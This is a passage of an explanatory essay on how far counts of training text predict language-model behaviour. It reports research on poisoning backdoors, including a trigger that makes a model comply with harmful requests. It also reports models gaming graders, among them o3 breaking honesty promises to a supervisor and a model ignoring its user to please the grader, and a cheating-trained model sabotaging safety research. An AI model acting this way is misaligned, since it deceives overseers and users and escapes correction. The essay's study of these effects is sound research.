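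A model still needs enough examples of the trigger to learn what follows it, which would explain why 100 documents failed. Souly and colleagues suspect that this learning depends on the number of successive training steps that include poisoned text. In a further experiment, the model needed more poisoned samples when many were packed into the same step. The researchers also note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset some of the dilution.

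The result held for two other behaviors. The researchers resumed the pretraining of a 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share between 0.1% and 5%, and success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples in training. They then fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, a finished assistant, to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Changing the amount of clean data again made little difference.

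However, further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned samples. The models also behaved normally without the trigger, even when a prompt contained a similar phrase, so the 250 documents had barely changed the models' propensity outside one artificial context.

For an ordinary bad habit, such as making threats during arguments, the proportion of similar contexts that contain the behavior should matter much more than it did for the trigger. The corpus contains millions of arguments in which somebody could make a threat, and in most of them nobody does. A few hundred extra threats would compete with all of that other text.

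### Late examples against earlier documents

A small amount of data can also override earlier text that contradicts it. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, using an invented world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. The dispatcher can either follow a charter, which divides the work among qualified crews regardless of price, or maximize profit by hiring the cheapest crew.

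The researchers midtrained one model on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter and another on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit. Both models then received general instruction training and 8,192 example assignments. In the basic version, every example was ambiguous, because the charter and the profit motive led to the same choice. The test used new cases where the two led to different choices.

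In a second version, the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with examples that favored the opposite motive from the documents. The table gives the results for GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, after 190 million tokens of midtraining.

| Midtraining documents | Example assignments | Test choices that match the documents |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | All ambiguous | 90% |
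| Charter | 2% favor profit | 13% |
| Profit | All ambiguous | 92% |
| Profit | 2% favor the charter | 46% |

The midtraining documents worked well when no examples conflicted with them, but 164 conflicting examples reversed the charter model's usual choice. The paper gives the total length of these examples as 45,000 tokens in one place and 80,000 in another. By either figure, the midtraining text was more than 2,000 times as long.

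Bayes' rule suggests why so few examples could do this. The 8,028 ambiguous examples are equally likely under both motives, so they provide no evidence about which one the dispatcher has. The other 164 all favor the profit motive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model initially assigns a 90% probability to the dispatcher following the charter, and that a charter-follower would break the rules to hire the cheapest crew 1% of the time, while a profit-seeker would do so 99% of the time. One such example would shift the odds from 9 to 1 in favor of the charter to 11 to 1 against it. Training a neural network is far less efficient than Bayesian updating, but the calculation shows that 2% of the examples can provide nearly all of the evidence.

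The conflicting examples also had the advantages of coming last and looking exactly like the test. The midtraining text both came earlier and took the form of documents, so the experiment doesn't show how much timing and format each mattered.

After seeing conflicting examples, the charter model chose the charter's crew much less often at higher prices. The charter model that had seen only ambiguous examples kept choosing that crew as the crew's price rose. Asking the models about their principles would not have revealed this difference, because in ordinary chats both showed knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about equally often.

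### Demonstrations and descriptions

Developers can't demonstrate every situation a model will meet, so they hope it will apply principles it has only read about. To test this, Baines and colleagues used fine-tuning examples that all favored the charter but involved only five of its seven clauses. The other two clauses appeared only in the midtraining documents.

The models followed the five demonstrated clauses whether or not they had trained on the charter documents, so the examples alone were enough to teach those clauses. On the other two clauses, training on the documents raised the share of correct choices from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, which is still well short of following the rules reliably.

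Many of the midtraining documents included worked cases of a dispatcher applying the charter. The researchers replaced the cases involving the two undemonstrated clauses with the same number of tokens of general description. The gain from midtraining then shrank "by a factor of 0.73" in GLM-4.5-Air and 0.35 in the Gemma model. Whether the gain shrank by those fractions or to those fractions, the models learned something from descriptions, but less than from demonstrations of the same length.

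A second invented setting gave a worse result. The researchers trained models on documents about "Python 4", a made-up version of the programming language in which every line ends with two semicolons and a statement can be true, false or "Perhaps". They then fine-tuned the models on programs that used four of its unusual rules. The models followed those four rules more often afterward, but followed four other rules, which they had only read about, less often.

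The documents also had less influence when the model was trained with reinforcement learning instead of example answers. In another Gemma model, charter midtraining increased charter-following by 34% after ordinary fine-tuning on ambiguous cases, but by only 8% after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model could reason in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still hired the cheapest crew.

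These findings fit OpenAI's disappointing results with documents about aligned AI better than Anthropic's encouraging ones. However, the dispatcher task is simple, and Baines and colleagues trained only one model for most conditions. Their instruction training used about a tenth as many tokens as the full Olmo 3 recipe, and they expect the leading developers to have better midtraining methods.

### Harmless facts that identify a character

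The conflicting examples displayed the behavior that the model adopted, but Jan Betley and colleagues showed in December 2025 that a model can adopt behavior that its fine-tuning examples don't display. They fine-tuned a model on 90 facts that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner's music. Each fact is harmless and true of many other people, so none identifies Hitler by itself. The trained model still took on a Hitler persona and became broadly misaligned.

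The same study included the experiment in which old-fashioned bird names made a model behave as though it were the 19th century. In a third experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second Terminator film. When they told the model that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it adopted the original Terminator's murderous goals, even though the fine-tuning data contained only the benevolent ones.

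The persona account explains these results as an inference from many weak clues. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives a certain character a starting probability of one in a billion, and that each fact is twice as likely to come from this character as from anyone else. One fact changes almost nothing, but the factors multiply. Since 2^30 is about 1.07 billion, the character is slightly more likely than not after 30 facts. After 40, the odds are about 1,100 to 1 in its favor. Real clues overlap (people who love Wagner are probably more likely than average to speak German), so the evidence would build up more slowly.

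A filter that checks one document at a time would pass all 90 facts, and a count of hateful statements in the fine-tuning data would be zero. The model could identify the character only because its pretraining text contained a great deal about Hitler and connected these details with his views.

Anthropic gives a similar explanation for a case in which training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. That training data contained misconduct, so a careful reader might have worried about it, whereas a reader could notice a problem with the 90 facts only by reading them together.

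### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described a stranger case, which they called subliminal learning. Here the data contain no clues about the trait that a person could recognize. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
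2. Discard any output that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. Fine-tune a "student", a copy of the same model without the instruction, on the remaining lists.
4. Ask the student to name its favorite animal.

The student becomes more likely to choose cats, and in some cases answers "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

This seems to happen because the instruction slightly changes which numbers the teacher tends to produce. The student learns to imitate that tendency, but the weights that produce its numbers also produce everything else it writes, so adjusting them to make certain numbers more likely can make "cat" more likely too. Zur and colleagues proposed in 2025 that certain tokens are entangled, so that making one more likely also makes the other more likely. Schrodi and colleagues traced the effect to the positions in the lists where the teacher and student would have predicted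 different tokens. When they excluded those positions from training, the effect disappeared.

In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the trait did not pass between models built on different base models, so the same list of numbers can pass a trait to one model but not to another. This makes sense if the signal depends on how a particular set of weights connects numbers with animals.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect depends heavily on the method of fine-tuning. Researchers often use LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them. For a matrix of weights W₀, the fine-tuned matrix is

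W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

where B and A are the learned matrices, α controls the size of the correction, and the rank r limits how complex it can be. The effect was weak at very low and very high ranks and strongest in between. It also disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned all of the weights. They suggest that at some ranks the model can match the teacher's numbers only by a change that also affects its taste in animals.

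The effect also depended on context. The table shows how often a student whose teacher preferred wolves named them, with the rank fixed at 32. The student, a Qwen model, named wolves 8.9% of the time before fine-tuning. The system prompts identified the model as either Qwen or ChatGPT.

| System prompt in fine-tuning | System prompt in the test | Responses that mention wolves |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 50.4% |
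| Qwen | None | 12.9% |
| Qwen | ChatGPT | 19.9% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 95.7% |
| ChatGPT | None | 13.0% |
| ChatGPT | Qwen | 0.7% |

For students fine-tuned on cat and eagle data, the researchers recovered most of the effect by switching on the LoRA correction only while the model processed the word "Qwen" in its system prompt. The word had become something like an unintended backdoor trigger.

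Subliminal learning worked for some animals but not others, such as dolphins, and it did not appear in Llama 3.1. Cloud and colleagues found it most reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so Nief and colleagues' explanation may not cover those results. In Nief and colleagues' experiments, the effect vanished when training adjusted all of a model's weights, as pretraining does. Subliminal learning is therefore a reason to be careful about fine-tuning on another model's output, but it is much weaker evidence about pretraining.

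### How a trait spreads through reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning doesn't need examples written by others, because it trains the model on its own answers. If a trait happens to be more common among the high-scoring answers, it will spread even if it isn't one of the grading criteria.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive how fast this happens. Let s be 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, so the average of s is T, the share of answers with the trait. Let ω be the factor by which a training step multiplies the probability of an answer. The probabilities still have to add up to 1 afterward, so the average of ω over the model's current answers is 1. The new share of answers with the trait is the average of ω × s, and the change is

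ΔT = E[ωs] − E[s] = E[ωs] − E[ω] E[s] = Cov(ω, s)

where E is the average over the model's current answers. The covariance is positive if training tends to favor answers that have the trait. Biologists know this as part of the Price equation, which describes how natural selection changes the average of a trait from one generation to the next.

In an invented example, a model flatters the user in 10% of its answers. The grader rewards only correctness, but 80% of the flattering answers are correct, compared with 50% of the others. A training step multiplies the probability of every correct answer by 1.1, and therefore that of every incorrect answer by about 0.89. This raises the share of flattering answers from 10% to about 10.6%. The change is small, but training consists of many steps. If flattering answers were no more accurate than the rest, their share would stay the same.

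Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking and tested it on a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a suggestion from the user. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The researchers varied how often the suggestion was right during training, then tested the model with wrong suggestions.

Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong suggestion. Following the user's suggestions was a good strategy for a model that was bad at arithmetic, so training strengthened it. The covariance formula closely tracked the change throughout. Nobody had added any text that showed or praised deference to users, and all the models had the same pretraining.

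In the formula, a trait that appears in none of the model's answers has a covariance of zero, so this process can't make it more common. Soubki and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation. Reinforcement learning has to start with behavior that the model already produces at least occasionally, and pretraining is one source of that behavior.

The starting rate can also affect the speed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* uses a rule in which each batch of training strengthens a behavior in proportion to

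π × Ā

where π is the share of the model's outputs that show the behavior and Ā is their average advantage, a measure of how much better they score than other attempts at the same problem. A behavior in 10% of outputs therefore gains ten times as fast as one in 1% of outputs with the same advantage. Beam's developers found that behavior before reinforcement learning was a useful guide to behavior afterward, but that its prevalence could change dramatically. Their predictions improved when they took both the starting rate and the advantage into account. That starting rate is a measurement of what the model does, which is much closer to a propensity than a count of its training text is.

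Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a more detailed framework, Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework is meant to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, so that developers can change the pressure responsible. One of its predictions is that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments.

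Working out what the grader rewards is useful on almost every task, while a trick for passing one kind of coding test is useful only on that kind of test. *Physics of RL*, an earlier essay, reaches a similar conclusion using a mathematical toy model. In that model, reasoning about reward can become dominant even if it starts out very rare, as long as training is varied enough. Starting frequency still matters, because the rarer the reasoning is at the start, the more variety it takes. But developers could not conclude from a very low rate before training that the rate would stay low.

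### Reward-seeking in OpenAI's o3

When a grader rewards the behavior developers intended, a model that tries to satisfy the grader acts the same as one that tries to do what its developers intended, so the two are hard to distinguish. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) presents a way to separate them. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

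The method changes those beliefs by fine-tuning two copies of a model on synthetic documents that make opposite claims. For example, one copy's documents claim that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other copy's documents claim the reverse. Both copies then get the same task. The more their behavior differs in line with what each was taught the grader rewards, the more reward-seeking the model is. Putting the claims in training documents instead of the prompt makes the model less likely to disbelieve them or recognize a test.

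Højmark and colleagues applied this to checkpoints of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. The checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training, came from a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model promises a supervisor that it will be honest and can then finish a coding job only by breaking that promise.

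| o3 checkpoint | Promises broken if the grader rewards task completion | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Both checkpoints came from the same run and had the same pretraining, so the amount of text about cheating or pleasing a grader can't explain the difference. The same kind of document also had a much larger effect on the late checkpoint, because reinforcement learning had made it more responsive to what the documents described.

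On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made honesty more salient to the model, whether they said the grader favored or opposed it. OpenAI had offered nearly the same explanation when documents about misaligned AI improved its models' behavior.

The trend was similar for harmless coding style choices, such as a preference for double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later checkpoints more often followed the grader's preferences over those of users or developers. The results changed much less during training when the documents described a disagreement between two parties other than the grader. Reinforcement learning had mainly increased sensitivity to the grader, rather than to instructions or authority in general.

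When a user asked for an odd number but other data in the prompt indicated that the grader rewarded even ones, one model decided in its written reasoning to ignore the user. Højmark and colleagues chose this and other examples for their clarity, so the examples don't show how common such reasoning was. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the two main o3 checkpoints discussed the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts.

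Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. It shifted toward the grader's supposed preferences by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. This suggests that training a model to cheat can make it more reward-seeking in general.

It's unclear how widely the o3 result applies. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, whose developers released versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. Olmo 3 may have had too little reinforcement learning, or the wrong kind, but one failed replication isn't enough to determine which. Højmark and colleagues themselves treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular range of situations. A model might think about graders on coding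 tasks like those in its training but never in casual conversation.

### Designed experiments and ordinary rare text

Researchers designed most of these experiments to produce a large effect from a small amount of data. Souly and colleagues used a trigger that the rest of the corpus would not contradict. Baines and colleagues made 98% of their examples uninformative, so the other 2% determined the result. Betley and colleagues chose 90 facts that all fit one man, and a random set of 90 would presumably fit nobody in particular. Subliminal learning can vanish when the system prompt changes. The o3 training run is an exception, since its developers were trying to improve the model's abilities, but the reward caused the behavior there, not a rare kind of text.

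A developer can't dismiss a behavior just because it is rare in or missing from the training data. But this doesn't mean that rare text usually has much influence. Most rare statements in a corpus are scattered, inconsistent with one another and outnumbered by other text in the same contexts. Even a coordinated set of 100 poisoned documents failed, while 250 succeeded. In Longpre and colleagues' experiments, removing the most toxic 2% of C4 made almost no difference to toxic output.

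## When frequency is a usable proxy for propensity

A model's output can follow the frequencies in its training text quite closely, outside of experiments designed to give rare text a large effect. The best-studied examples are word order in fixed pairs, factual recall, and assumptions about which jobs men and women do. These examples also show what must be true for a count to predict behavior.

### Word order in fixed pairs

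English speakers nearly always say "bread and butter" rather than "butter and bread", although both are grammatical and mean the same thing. Linguists call such pairs binomials. Which order people choose depends partly on what they have heard before and partly on general preferences, such as putting short words before long ones. The general preferences matter most for rare pairs like "alibis and excuses", which a college-age speaker may have heard only once.

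Houghton, Sagae and Morgan (2025), in *The Role of Abstract Representations and Observed Preferences*, tested whether language models choose in the same way. For 594 English pairs, they calculated the probability that each of eight models, with between 124 million and 70 billion parameters, gave to each order after the words "Next item:". They then used a regression to separate the effect of each order's frequency in Google's n-gram counts from the effect of the general preferences.

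The observed frequencies had an effect in every model, and the effect was stronger for common pairs. The general preferences had no detectable effect, even for rare pairs. The models may still have learned those preferences but not use them for pairs they have already seen.

A model can favor the same order of a word pair as most writers without matching the strength of their preference, for example by giving a probability of 95% to an order that 70% of writers use. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models*, looked for such differences in 75 word pairs translated into eight languages. The six models they tested usually favored the more common order, especially for strongly fixed pairs, but matched the strength of the preference less well. The strength was fairly close in English. In Indonesian and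 Turkish, the models often favored the more common order but were far off on strength.

Neither study counted the models' own training text. Both used other large corpora as a substitute, which may explain some of the mismatch.

The word order in a phrase like "bread and butter" is a propensity, since any of these models could write either order. It is also among the easiest propensities to predict from a count. Both orders fit the same place in a sentence, so comparing their counts gives a conditional frequency. The choice hardly depends on the speaker or their opinions, and no developer has a reason to train a model to say "butter and bread".

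### Common and rare facts

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues compared models' accuracy on trivia questions with the number of relevant documents in their training text. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

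On a similar set of questions, people given the relevant text did best when few training documents covered the fact, so questions about rare facts were not simply harder.

The count was rough. Kandpal and colleagues checked one document counted as relevant for each of 300 questions. 33% of these documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained some useful information. A noisy count can still reveal a trend over thousands of questions, but it provides little information about any one of them.

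Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied how frequency affects the way a model represents facts. For some relations, such as the one between a country and its largest city, a single simple formula approximates what the model does:

o ≈ Ws + b

Here s is the model's internal representation of the country, o is its representation of the city, and the same W and b work for nearly every country. This kind of representation consistently appeared once the two halves of a relation's facts had occurred together often enough, no matter when in pretraining that happened. The average needed was about 1,000 times for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, 2,000 for GPT-J (6 billion parameters), and 4,000 for a smaller OLMo model.

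A model can still know facts that fall below the threshold. For example, the larger OLMo model named the right constellation for 84% of stars when given five examples in the prompt, even though a star and its constellation had appeared together only about 21 times on average in the training text.

Model size also matters. In *Predictable Confabulations* by Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), 38 models each listed ten scholarly references on 24 topics, and an automated system checked them. The researchers fitted this formula to the results for 16 of the models:

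quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. The two variables explained 60% of the variation in quality, and between 74% and 94% within a single family of models. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from 100 works to 1,000 raises the total as much as going from 100,000 to a million. The researchers used the number of works as a stand-in for the amount of training text, which they could not count.

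In the strongest models, frequency seems to affect how easily they can recall a fact more than whether they have stored it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, counting a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the text that originally preceded it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without written reasoning they could not reliably answer questions about 25% to 33% of them.

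Models stored popular and obscure facts at rates only a few percentage points apart, but their recall rates for the two often differed by more than 25 points. *LUMOS* (2026) reports a similar pattern for people and things that appear only once in a corpus. Models with 7 to 32 billion parameters correctly answered 54% to 68% of multiple-choice questions about them, compared with 25% for guessing, but could not consistently recall the same facts.

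Recalling a fact on request is a capability. These studies support using frequency to estimate what a model knows, including what it knows about lying or blackmail, but they don't show that it tends to lie or blackmail. They also suggest that cutting the amount of text about a subject is a slow way to reduce what a model knows about it.

### Gender stereotypes and bias amplification

Gender stereotyping of occupations is a propensity. A model can write about a male nurse when asked, but researchers want to know which gender it chooses when the prompt doesn't specify one.

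Models sometimes exaggerate the pattern in their training text, which researchers call bias amplification. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes a measure that Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2017:

b(word, man) = c(word, man) / [c(word, man) + c(word, woman)]

where c counts how often the word occurs with each gender. If "engineer" occurs with men 80% of the time in the training text and 90% of the time in the output, the model has amplified the bias by 10 percentage points.

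In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) compared gender bias in the Dolma corpus with gender bias in an early 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on it. They sampled up to 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations and counted the gendered words in the same sentence as the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. The researchers then had the base model continue neutral openings such as "On a typical day, the carpenter".

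The gender split for each occupation in the model's output correlated strongly with the split in the corpus but was more lopsided. On average, the more common gender for an occupation accounted for about 75% of the gendered text in the corpus and 85% in the output. For construction jobs, the male share was 87% in the corpus and 93% in the output.

It's unclear why models amplify preferences in their training data. *Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization* (2020) suggested that overfitting might contribute but left the question open. Greedy decoding would exaggerate any preference, but Thaler and colleagues found amplification even when they sampled from the unadjusted probabilities. Changing the sampling method made little difference.

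Some of the amplification may be an artifact of counting. "The carpenter showed her the table" counts as an association between carpenters and women, even if the carpenter is a man. Enough sentences like this would make the corpus look less stereotyped than it is, and a model that had learned the true pattern would then appear to exaggerate it.

The pattern changed after instruction tuning, a form of post-training. The model's two tuned versions tended to over-represent women, although 61% of the gender associations in the first version's tuning data were male.

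In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) followed this shift through each training stage of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. They asked for stories about people in 15 occupations without specifying gender. Compared with the base model, the odds of a female character were 2.31 times as high after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 times after DPO and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. If half of the base model's characters had been female, about 76% would be female after reinforcement learning.

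The fine-tuning data don't explain the shift. Female words were only 7.7% more common than male words in the data, and most of the 15 occupations appeared mainly with men, so a count by occupation would have predicted a change in the opposite direction. Part of the jump after fine-tuning could be due to the prompts, because the base model needed a different kind of prompt. The later increases don't have this problem, but they are small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates.

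Even so, the order of the occupations stayed largely the same. Carpenters and mechanics were still the least likely to be women, and nurses and secretaries the most likely. The pretraining pattern still predicted fairly well which jobs would have the most female characters, but not how many each would have.

### Conditions for using a count

Word order, facts and stereotypes suggest when a count of training text is informative about a model's behavior. Six conditions matter most.

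The count should come from contexts similar to those where people will use the model. Comparing counts of "bread and butter" and "butter and bread" meets this condition automatically, but counting threats across a whole corpus does not. For an assistant, the most relevant text is probably text in which an AI system or a helpful professional responds to someone.

A useful count also records who performs the behavior and whether the text approves of it, condemns it or claims that AI systems typically do it. Hu and colleagues' two sets of documents mentioned reward hacking at similar rates but usually had opposite effects. Developers could collect this information from a random sample of a few thousand matches.

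When people use counts to compare models, the models should differ only in the data being counted, because any other difference could explain the result. Under Smith and colleagues' formula, for example, a larger model could recall a topic as well as a smaller model that had seen much more text about it.

The shares should lie within a range that someone has already tested, because the effect of adding or removing text is not linear. A trend between 5% and 20% is weak evidence about what happens at 0.01%. Longpre and colleagues saw almost no change in toxic output after removing the most toxic 2% of C4, but a large drop after removing 39%. In the 4chan experiments, the benefit peaked at a share of about 10%.

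For frequency to be a usable proxy, later training should neither target nor reward the behavior. A pretraining count describes where post-training starts, and Gadhia and colleagues' results show how far a model can move from there without anyone expecting it. Threats and deception usually fail this condition because developers train assistants not to threaten or deceive people, while reinforcement learning can reward deception that raises a score. Counts should work better for base models and for assistant habits that developers don't care about.

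Anyone who reports a behavior's share of the training text should also report the number of documents, because a tiny share of a very large corpus can still contain enough documents to affect the model. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough for their attack to work at every model size they tested.

### An invented case of filtering out AI deception

Suppose a developer has a corpus of one billion documents, and 0.4% of them depict an AI system deceiving people. The developer replaces most of these with unrelated text and announces that the share is now 0.04%. These figures are invented.

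The filter has removed 90% of the original 4 million documents, leaving 400,000. That is 1,600 times as many as the 250 documents that created a backdoor. The remaining documents are too scattered and inconsistent to work like a backdoor, but their small share, 0.04%, is no reason to ignore them.

The model will almost certainly still know what AI deception is. In Merullo and colleagues' experiments, facts needed at most a few thousand co-occurrences to be well represented, so an idea discussed in 400,000 documents should be at least as easy to learn. The model could also learn how to deceive people from the much larger amount of text about human liars.

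The filter's effect on the conditional frequency depends on what else it removes. Suppose 20 million of the original documents show how AI systems behave, whether honestly or not. A precise filter removes only the deceptive cases, while a crude one, like a keyword filter that deletes most pages about AI, also removes honest cases.

| Corpus | Documents showing AI behavior | Documents depicting AI deception | Share of the whole corpus | Share of documents showing AI behavior |
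|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20,000,000 | 4,000,000 | 0.4% | 20% |
| After a precise filter | 16,400,000 | 400,000 | 0.04% | 2.4% |
| After a crude filter | 2,000,000 | 400,000 | 0.04% | 20% |

Both filters justify the developer's announcement. But after the crude filter, an AI character in the training text is just as likely to be deceptive as before. A base model trained on this corpus might write about AI less fluently without making its AI characters any more honest.

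The announcement also doesn't show how the remaining documents portray deception. Safety papers and critical news reports often use words like "deception", so a filter may catch them easily, but it may miss a short story in which an AI lies to its owner and nobody comments on the lie. The 400,000 remaining documents could therefore be less critical of deception than the ones the filter removed.

The 0.04% figure may itself be uncertain. If the developer hand-checked a random sample of 10,000 filtered documents and found four that depict AI deception, the best estimate would be 0.04%. But with only four cases, the true number of such documents in the corpus could plausibly be anywhere from about 100,000 to one million. Checking 100,000 documents would narrow the range considerably, but it would take ten times as much work.

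If the developer's new model deceives testers less than the previous one, the filter might be responsible, but so might a larger model, better fine-tuning or the text that replaced the deleted documents. No one has published a test of this particular cut that would show how large an effect to expect. The closest experiments, by Tice and colleagues, changed the data in other ways.

Post-training makes frequency a much less reliable guide to propensity, because it tries to reduce deception but may also reward it. Højmark and colleagues found large differences in promise-breaking between two versions of o3 with identical pretraining, so a low frequency in the pretraining text doesn't guarantee a low rate after post-training.

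The developer can fairly claim that the model had much less exposure to depictions of AI deception. If the filter was precise, the developer can also reasonably expect the *base* model to depict deceptive AI somewhat less often when it continues similar text. The cut doesn't show that the deployed assistant rarely deceives people, or that it can't.

### Training models with and without the text

The most direct way to find the effect of some text is to train two models that differ only in whether their training data included it. Kandpal and colleagues did this with a 4.8-billion-parameter model. They chose trivia questions with different numbers of relevant documents, deleted all those documents from C4 and trained a second model on the rest. Accuracy fell most on questions that originally had many relevant documents, which is good evidence that the documents had caused the earlier correlation.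 But the deletions removed about 30% of C4, and the second model trained for fewer steps, which may account for a little of the drop.

Removing direct examples from training text doesn't always stop a model from learning what they teach. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of small models, one with and one without sentences that mention both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. They also removed sentences that mention only one half, unless that half was very common. In a model trained on Wikipedia, these removals lowered accuracy on facts that the text had covered only from 20.5% to 17.3%.

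The models could apparently infer many answers from indirect evidence. Some answers improved, because removing text about Warsaw made the models less likely to answer "Warsaw" when asked about other capitals. A model might also learn about deception indirectly, which is another reason not to expect too much from the developer's filter.

Matched training is expensive. Each of Tice and colleagues' fairly small models cost about $35,000, and a frontier model would cost far more. Researchers therefore tend to use small models and train each version only once, which makes small differences hard to interpret. To study assistants, they also have to repeat post-training on both versions. The deception developer could reduce the cost by comparing two smaller models first, though the result might not carry over to the large one.

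### Tracing outputs to training examples

Influence functions try to estimate the effect of removing a training example without training another model. Sindlinger and colleagues give the standard formula:

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training example, z′ is the output to explain, and L is the loss. The gradient ∇L is the direction of weight change that raises the loss fastest. The Hessian matrix H describes how the total loss curves in different directions. The score is high when learning from the training example also makes the output more likely, after correcting for that curvature.

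The Hessian of a language model is too large to calculate exactly, so researchers approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true of language models.

For facts, the most influential training examples are often of the most frequent kind. Sindlinger and colleagues looked at the ten most influential sentences for each fact a model had learned. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of these sentences mentioned only one half of the fact, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. Sentences that mention only one half are also much more common in the corpus. The researchers consider the result partly reasonable, since a model can learn which answers are likely in general without learning the particular fact.

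Some of the high scores came from the method itself. The researchers scaled the gradients so that unusually large ones would not dominate, which gave extra weight to very short sentences. As a result, fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." ranked highly although they contain almost no information.

They also tested the methods on grammar, where they knew which sentences contained the relevant construction. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked examples contained it. For reflexive words such as "himself", the best influence method reached only 30%, while a keyword search found the right sentences every time. Many of the examples without a reflexive word were still relevant, such as "the boy hurt his knee" for "the boy hurt himself".

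Results for larger models are also mixed. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ruis and colleagues, which examined models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. In that study, documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential only 30% to 55% of the time.

Examples that add equally to a frequency count can differ greatly in influence. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Olmo 3 on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. About 45% of the model's answers to a set of test questions were then misaligned. They then removed different selections of 20% of the examples and retrained the model 12 times for each selection.

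| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | about 45% |
| Most influential 20% | about 40% |
| Least influential 20% | almost 55% |

Every selection removed the same number of harmful examples, but the rate of misaligned answers fell in one case and rose in another. The influence scores predicted these effects better than a classifier's harmfulness ratings did. Training on 5% of the data produced from 20% to 60% misaligned answers, depending on which 5% the researchers chose.

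The most influential examples also varied between models. Scores from one model still helped to select data for another, but not as well as the second model's own scores. A developer therefore can't make one permanent list of dangerous documents. These results also come from fine-tuning on a few thousand examples, all of them bad advice, so the scores might work less well on a pretraining corpus in which such advice is rare.

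Influence methods take less compute than retraining a model for every example, but they still take a lot. Sindlinger and colleagues used 1,730 GPU-hours, including training the models and failed runs, even though their models were tiny by current standards and they ranked only a sample of about five million sentences. For a question that involves a single word or name, counting takes much less compute per term. Merullo and colleagues counted about 10,000 terms in two trillion tokens in roughly a day on 900 processors.

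Even a good approximation should be used with caution. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that influence estimates can correspond only weakly to what happens when researchers remove or reweight the data. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim. Anyone using influence scores to blame a model's deception on science fiction, for example, should try several methods and check the result by retraining.

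### Testing behavior directly

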